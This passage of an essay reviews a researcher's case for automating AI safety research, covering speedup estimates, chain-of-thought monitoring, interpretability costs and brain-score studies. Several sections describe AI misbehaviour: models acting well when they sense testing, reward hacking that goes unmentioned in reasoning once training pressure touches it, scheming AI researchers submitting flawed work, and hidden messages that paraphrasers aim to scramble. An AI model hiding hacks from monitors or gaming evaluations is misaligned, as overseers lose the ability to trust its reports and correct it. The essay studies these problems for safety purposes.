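Wehner agrees with Cirstea that safety research needs less computing power, but they disagree about how much this matters. Wehner did not calculate how much weight computing power would need for the two averages to meet, but the model's figures are enough to work it out. Before the division by 8.6, safety is about 10.7 points behind, and each extra unit of weight on computing power narrows the gap by 3.62 points, the difference between 8.07 and 4.45. The weight would therefore have to rise by about 2.9, from 2.5 to 5.4. Computing power would then count for more than twice as much as clear feedback, which is hard to believe when both Anthropic studies depended on having a clear score. Leaving out alignment theory,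 which is not part of prosaic research, only raises the safety average to 5.50.

One reader of Wehner's post objected that capabilities research will slow down as models improve, because testing them on tasks that last weeks takes a long time. Many safety experiments could stay short. Chen and colleagues worry instead that the more serious alignment failures may show up only when agents work for days, which would slow safety research while capabilities research still gets quick feedback.

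Better safety benchmarks would help safety catch up, but Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives a reason to trust them less than capabilities benchmarks. A model can behave well because it has noticed it is being tested, whereas it can't fake the ability to solve a hard maths problem. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview model, it found signs of such awareness in 29% of test transcripts, though the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Suppressing the awareness made the model behave somewhat worse. In their production test, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested, but this doesn't reduce the awareness it already had.

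Lermen adds that alignment researchers must answer conceptual questions that capabilities researchers can ignore, such as what a system should do when the people it serves give it conflicting instructions. He also expects a lag in safety to become more dangerous as progress speeds up. The computing power available to AI companies doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Together these double effective computing power about every 3.7 months (1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7), even before AI takes over the research. If AI takes over, and its rate of improvement is proportional to its ability, growth will be exponential unless slow experiments or scarce chips hold it back.

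Cirstea's argument is good for safety problems that already have trustworthy, easy-to-run tests, but Wehner and Lermen's argument is stronger for safety research as a whole.

### Ten times faster, then a pause

In an undated comment, Cirstea said he was "pretty confident" that AI could speed up prosaic safety research at least tenfold without adding more than 1% a year to existential risk. As evidence, he pointed out that models could already do software tasks of around four hours and win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad while posing little danger.

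If AI did 80% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would be only five times faster. A tenfold speedup would require cutting people's share to a tenth of the original work. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher who works on breaking neural networks into simpler parts thought a tenfold speedup was possible and that better tools alone could make the work three to five times faster. Two months later, the estimate for tools had fallen to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments took longer and the results were harder to interpret.

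The 1% isn't based on a calculation, and the models have become more capable since Cirstea made the comment. But the risk would be small compared with the benefit if he is right about the speed-up. He puts the overall danger at about 20%, so a year at 1% risk would be offset if ten years' worth of research removed a twentieth of that danger. He also thinks much of the danger comes from governance, which makes that reduction less certain.

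Cirstea's view of a pause follows from the same reasoning. Around November 2024, he wrote that a pause or international coordination on powerful AI would "probably be net good", depending on the details. In a later, undated comment, he said the best time to pause would very likely be after AI had automated safety research, or at least sped up the prosaic part about tenfold, and that neither had happened yet. A pause before then would leave the work to a small number of people. The researcher who revised the estimate for tools opposes pushing capabilities until they are useful enough and then stopping, because "the more momentum something has, the longer it takes to stop it".

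There is also no agreed way to tell when research has become ten times faster. Neither Anthropic study measured how much time the agents saved a working research team. Cirstea seems aware of this gap, since he asked the author of another automated project how many hours of human work the project equaled and how much the automation had helped.

He is cautious about dates. In his November 2023 proposal, he gave OpenAI's deadline, then less than four years away, as an example of automation coming soon. In December 2024, he wrote that it was hard to be confident about what AI agents would be able to do "even in just 3 years' time", because computing power for training was growing about tenfold a year and companies might push harder to automate machine learning. He also thought smaller, more efficient models could "soon" make agents much more competitive at AI research. He gave no median forecast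 in any of these remarks.

If the time is short, funders need to spend sooner, and Cirstea was dismayed by how slowly they were moving. In late 2024, after reading an overview of the field's funding, he called the situation "much worse than I thought", both because so much money was unspent and because too much of the rest went to evaluations. He thought the field could use $300 million a year. At $22 per agent-hour, the cost in the weak-to-strong study, that would buy about 13.6 million hours a year. If an hour from an agent is worth an hour from a researcher, this is around 6,800 years of full-time work, a tiny fraction of the millions of person-years he hopes for.

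## Reading a model through its reasoning, its internals and the brain

Buying more agent-hours helps only if someone can tell what the agents are doing. Cirstea proposed, as one precaution, a monitor that reads the AI researchers' intermediate steps. The argument for delegation depends on something like this at every stage, because a scheming AI researcher could hand over flawed safety research that looks sound. Cirstea has looked for ways to read models through their written reasoning, their internal activity, and the similarities between that activity and the brain's.

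### What a model can do without writing it down

A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is most useful to a monitor if the model needs it. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down and read it back.

Cirstea thinks that in practice a model can make very few reasoning steps, or "hops", internally. Naming the river that runs through the capital of Hungary takes two hops, from Hungary to Budapest and from Budapest to the Danube. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka in late 2024, Cirstea argued that transformers could not reliably make even two hops internally, that three seemed "kind of out of the question right now", and that larger models did not do much better. He cited a paper that tests models on questions they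 can't answer by a shortcut, such as relying on having often seen "Hungary" near "Danube".

Scheming seems to take more reasoning steps than that. A model would have to infer that it is in training, that its developers will change its aims if they notice them, and that it should therefore behave well for now. If it can't do this silently, the plan should appear in its written reasoning. Cirstea accepted that current models might skip these steps because they had memorised facts about deceptive AI from their training data. He suggested filtering the data and making models unlearn whatever the filter missed.

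Habryka had predicted that written reasoning would become less faithful as models improved, because they would do the same work internally. As a simple check, he proposed giving a model a difficult problem and forcing it to start its answer with the very next token. The model then shows no reasoning but usually gets the answer right. In his view, models need visible reasoning only for the hardest problems they can solve. Cirstea replied that he doubted transformers could reason robustly over several hops, though he accepted that they could memorise shortcuts. Habryka then asked what definition of multi-hop reasoning would exclude getting mathematical proofs right and answering novel physics questions.

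Habryka's question is a good one, because a monitor that reads text misses a bad plan whether the model reached it by reasoning or by a shortcut. The hardest problems a model can solve also change with every new model. Cirstea's argument is stronger for long plans, because an agent sabotaging a research project over several days probably has to keep notes somewhere.

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to use untrusted AI safely, worried about a different kind of system, one that reasons at length in a form people can't read after a great deal of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Cirstea thought such systems would not matter much if they came after safer ones had automated safety research at about human level. Greenblatt agreed about the timing. But the safer systems Cirstea had in mind learned mostly by imitation, and companies soon turned to more reinforcement learning. When someone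 at OpenAI described o3 as an ordinary language model with even more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, Cirstea asked Greenblatt whether this was strong evidence that o3 did not think in a private language, and Greenblatt said no.

### What happens when training touches the reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek had penalised its R1 model for switching between languages in its reasoning. Cirstea found this encouraging because a company that said little about safety had still made its model's reasoning easier to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thought it was a shame. He said that training the reasoning to look a certain way was like "training on the test set", because it hides how the model would think without that training.

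Google has since measured something close to what Kokotajlo feared. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) also describes a comparison run without this pressure on the reasoning, in which the model kept discussing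 its hacks about as often as before, so the pressure was probably the cause.

This complicates Cirstea's remedy without refuting his claim about hops, since cheating on a coding task may take hardly any planning. He had hoped that developers would "deliberately add optimization pressures towards externalized reasoning", but they would have to do so without rewarding the model for reasoning that merely looks clean. Even before the pressure took effect, a monitor that read only the text would have missed one hack in nine. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

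A second, simpler model could rewrite each line of the main model's reasoning in different words before the main model continues, which should scramble any hidden code. When Cirstea asked how much computation this would add, Kokotajlo guessed about 30% for a paraphraser a tenth the size of the main model writing three versions of each passage (3 × 1/10). A specialised paraphraser ten times smaller again would reduce that to 3%. The main model could still leave things out of its written reasoning.

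### Labels for every neuron

A model's internal activity may show what its text leaves out, but there is an enormous amount of activity to read. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023, posted as So8res) that having a model's weights is a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of interpretability research undermines that hope. Automated interpretability is an attempt to speed up this research by using AI systems to explain what a model's internal parts do.

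*LLM Explains Neurons in LLMs* summarises an early version from OpenAI, which used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 gets passages of text in which a neuron is active, with a number beside each token for how strongly the neuron responded, and writes a short label. To score the label, a model given only the label predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of new text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real activity. Neuronpedia, a public site that collects such labels, has one by GPT-4o-mini that reads "phrases related to cost and expenditures". A model given this label should predict high activity on "rent" and "invoice" and low activity on "rabbit", so the score drops if the unit also responds to "rabbit".

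In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues published labels for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. A small model wrote the labels, which were about as good as a human expert's on automatic measures. Cirstea cites an estimate from their organisation, Transluce, of less than 5 cents per neuron. At that rate, labelling all 458,752 of Llama's neurons (32 layers of 14,336) costs at most about $22,900, which is not much more than Anthropic spent on the agents in its weak-to-strong study.

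Price is therefore not the main obstacle. Bau Lab's teaching page *Automated Interpretability* warns that label scores "plummet" as the model under study gets larger. A label also describes when a neuron is active, not what the rest of the network does with that activity. The page also describes MAIA, an agent that proposes inputs, observes the neuron's response and uses it to design the next experiment. Cirstea cited MAIA as evidence that language models can already do this kind of research, and suggested combining it with Transluce's labels.

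### What one dollar buys

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break a model's internal activity into separate, more readable features. It rebuilds the activity x, a long list of numbers, as a sum of fixed directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

In a common version, training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). Here b is a constant and no fᵢ is negative. The first term penalises differences between x and its copy x̂, and the second pushes most of the feature strengths fᵢ to zero, so only a few features are active at a time.

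These features are also cheap to label. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million of them in GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

Adam Karvonen, an interpretability researcher, told Cirstea that a training run for sparse autoencoders often cost around a dollar. When Cirstea, surprised, asked what that included, Karvonen said it paid for training six autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features and a different level of sparsity, on 200 million tokens of activity from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The price included running Gemma to produce the activity. Karvonen thought runs of this size were large enough to test real improvements to the method, and he named two published designs as examples.

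Cirstea had raised the idea of giving such work to automated scientists, perhaps "in the not-very-near future". Karvonen thought it could be a good early target, because the field was young and had plenty of easy improvements left, and because an agent could change the training objective, run the training and get a score. Testing a thousand ideas would cost about a thousand dollars. However, the benchmark results they were discussing showed that the best autoencoder depends on its intended use, and that a single combined score would hide the trade-offs. An agent could optimise any one of the measures without making models easier to understand.

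Lucius Bushnaq doubted that interpretability tools delivered what safety researchers wanted from them. He pointed to tests that used linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) and sparse autoencoders to detect lying, and compared them with GPT-4o, which only read the model's chain of thought and guessed. If the tools struggled to beat GPT-4o, he wrote, they were revealing nothing beyond what the transcript already showed. He acknowledged that a probe could pick up hidden information and still score no better because of other weaknesses.

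Cirstea has no recorded reply to the objection beyond the remark that prompted it, which linked to a post called *Catching AIs red-handed*. He may have meant that a detector needn't be very good if catching a schemer once is enough to make a company act, but he didn't say so. A better answer is Anthropic's later finding that Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity showed far more awareness of being tested than the model put into words.

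By 2026 labelling was routine, and the debate had moved on to which parts of a model are worth labelling. In *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons responsible for a concept such as "cat" and compared how models and people organise concepts. The neurons they found matched human judgements about as well as people match one another, and significantly better than sparse autoencoder features did. This supports the idea that models and people share concepts, but weakens the case for spending a thousand dollars on better autoencoders.

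Soares also expected that understanding how models think would show people how to make them more capable before it showed how to align them. Labels that are easy to produce make this worry more serious. Cirstea hopes that safety research will speed up first, which requires that Soares be wrong or that companies hold back.

### Predicting brain scans

Cirstea's interest in shared concepts goes back to his linkposts about neuroscience. The usual measure is a brain score, which is how well a linear function of a model's internal activity predicts brain recordings of people given the same text or images. Let xᵢ be the model's activity on sentence i, and yᵢ the response of one brain region in a person who reads that sentence. Researchers choose weights w and a constant b to minimise

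Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ|w|²

where the last term, which some studies leave out, keeps the weights small. They then predict the responses to new sentences and take the correlation between the predicted and real values. Suppose the predictions for four new sentences are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the scanner records 2, 1, 4 and 3. The correlation is 0.6, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance.

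Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) found in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* that larger language models better predict brain activity measured by fMRI, a scanning method that tracks blood flow. Prediction improved by about 15% across three subjects as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, or roughly 2% with each doubling in size. In a few brain areas, prediction was close to the limit set by noise in the scans. Cirstea shared the paper on LessWrong and has cited it several times since.

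Later work makes it less clear what the score measures. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training and found that their likeness to the brain's language network tracks their grasp of linguistic rules more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning. Gao, Ma and colleagues, in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (2025), found that a model's size affects the likeness more than instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. This is awkward for Cirstea, since instruction tuning changes a model's behaviour a great deal. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) is more encouraging for him. It finds the likeness in regions that represent a concept whether it is presented in words or pictures, so grammar can't fully explain it.

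### From shared concepts to good behaviour

Soares's post also drew a distinction that bears on all this work. He thought it obvious that AI would be able to figure out what humans want, and that getting it to care was the hard part. In the comments, someone asked what evidence of progress on caring would look like. Another commenter, answering in Soares's place, wanted a good theoretical argument that some way of building AI would produce a system that cared about its user. Cirstea offered an outline in three parts:

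1. Models represent human-like concepts and values well, including ones that matter for alignment. He cited the fMRI scaling paper as evidence, along with models' behaviour.
2. Developers can make deceptive strategies unlikely, or the concepts behind them less accessible. They can test for awareness of being in training, watch the written reasoning, and erase relevant concepts from the model.
3. Fine-tuning (further training on particular behaviour) favours strategies that use more accessible concepts. One of the two papers he cited for this is his own, from 2023.

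If a model can easily represent "what this person wants" but not "how to look good until nobody is watching", training it to be helpful should teach it to do what the person wants.

The commenter accepted the third part as perhaps true by definition, and agreed that the second would be enough if somebody could show it, but thought showing it would be nearly as hard as the original problem. The commenter didn't consider the brain papers much evidence for the first part, since they showed that one can "sort of model brain activations by language model activations". Better evidence, in the commenter's view, would show that a model represents some particular concept really well and that the concept matters for alignment. Cirstea conceded that the papers were "not that relevant to alignment" and said he had meant them mostly as examples of method.

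The concession was right, but it means his case depends mostly on the second part, which fits badly with the rest of his plan. An AI researcher that studies scheming has to know a lot about deception, so developers can't erase the concept from the systems they want to delegate to. They would have to rely on reading the systems' reasoning and on tests, despite the weaknesses that Google's result exposed.

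### The moral reasoning experiment

Cirstea mentioned in the same exchange that he had a project under way on something closer to alignment. He supervised the project, which came from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, and did most of the conceptual work. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) asked whether training a language model on brain scans of people making moral judgements would improve the model's own judgements.

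They used existing brain scans of people who read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each action from 1 to 4. They gave small language models (108 million to roughly 900 million parameters) an extra output layer that predicted activity in 1,024 brain regions. They trained some models on these scans, some on ETHICS, a set of moral questions with agreed answers, and some on both. They did 450 training runs in all.

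The brain data did not consistently improve the answers to the moral questions, and no form of training significantly raised the brain score:

| Model | Brain score before training | After ETHICS | After ETHICS and scans together |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | not reported | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.266 | 0.273 |

The control result is more damaging than the table. Karpov and colleagues included visual regions of the brain, where they expected no improvement, but the models did no better in the regions of interest than in the visual ones. The scores may therefore have had little to do with moral reasoning.

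The team's forum post, *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, fairly calls the attempt "inconclusive". The scanner took only one image every two seconds, only one team member, who joined late, had experience with such data, and the models were small even for the time. A larger experiment could still find an effect, but this one, the most direct test of Cirstea's interest in the brain, gave him no result to build on.

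He was still interested in 2024, when he gave a short talk at a Foresight Institute workshop on neurotechnology, brain–computer interfaces and whole brain emulation for safe AI, and posted the slides. That November, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) included training on brain data among seven ways that neuroscience might help AI safety, and described many of the proposals in the area as "embryonic".

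Around the same time, Cirstea suggested that developers watch for a very sharp fall in a model's brain score, which might mean that the model had begun to represent language in a non-human way or to hide messages in its text. He called this a "somewhat wild idea" and wanted larger and more detailed brain recordings for it.

A drop in brain score could easily be a false alarm. RoBERTa's score fell by 16% after training on moral questions, although a difference that size may be noise. The score could also miss a real change in how a model reasons if it mostly reflects grammar, because the model might still process ordinary sentences much as people do. Someone could test this by training a small model to hide messages in its reasoning and checking whether its brain score drops.
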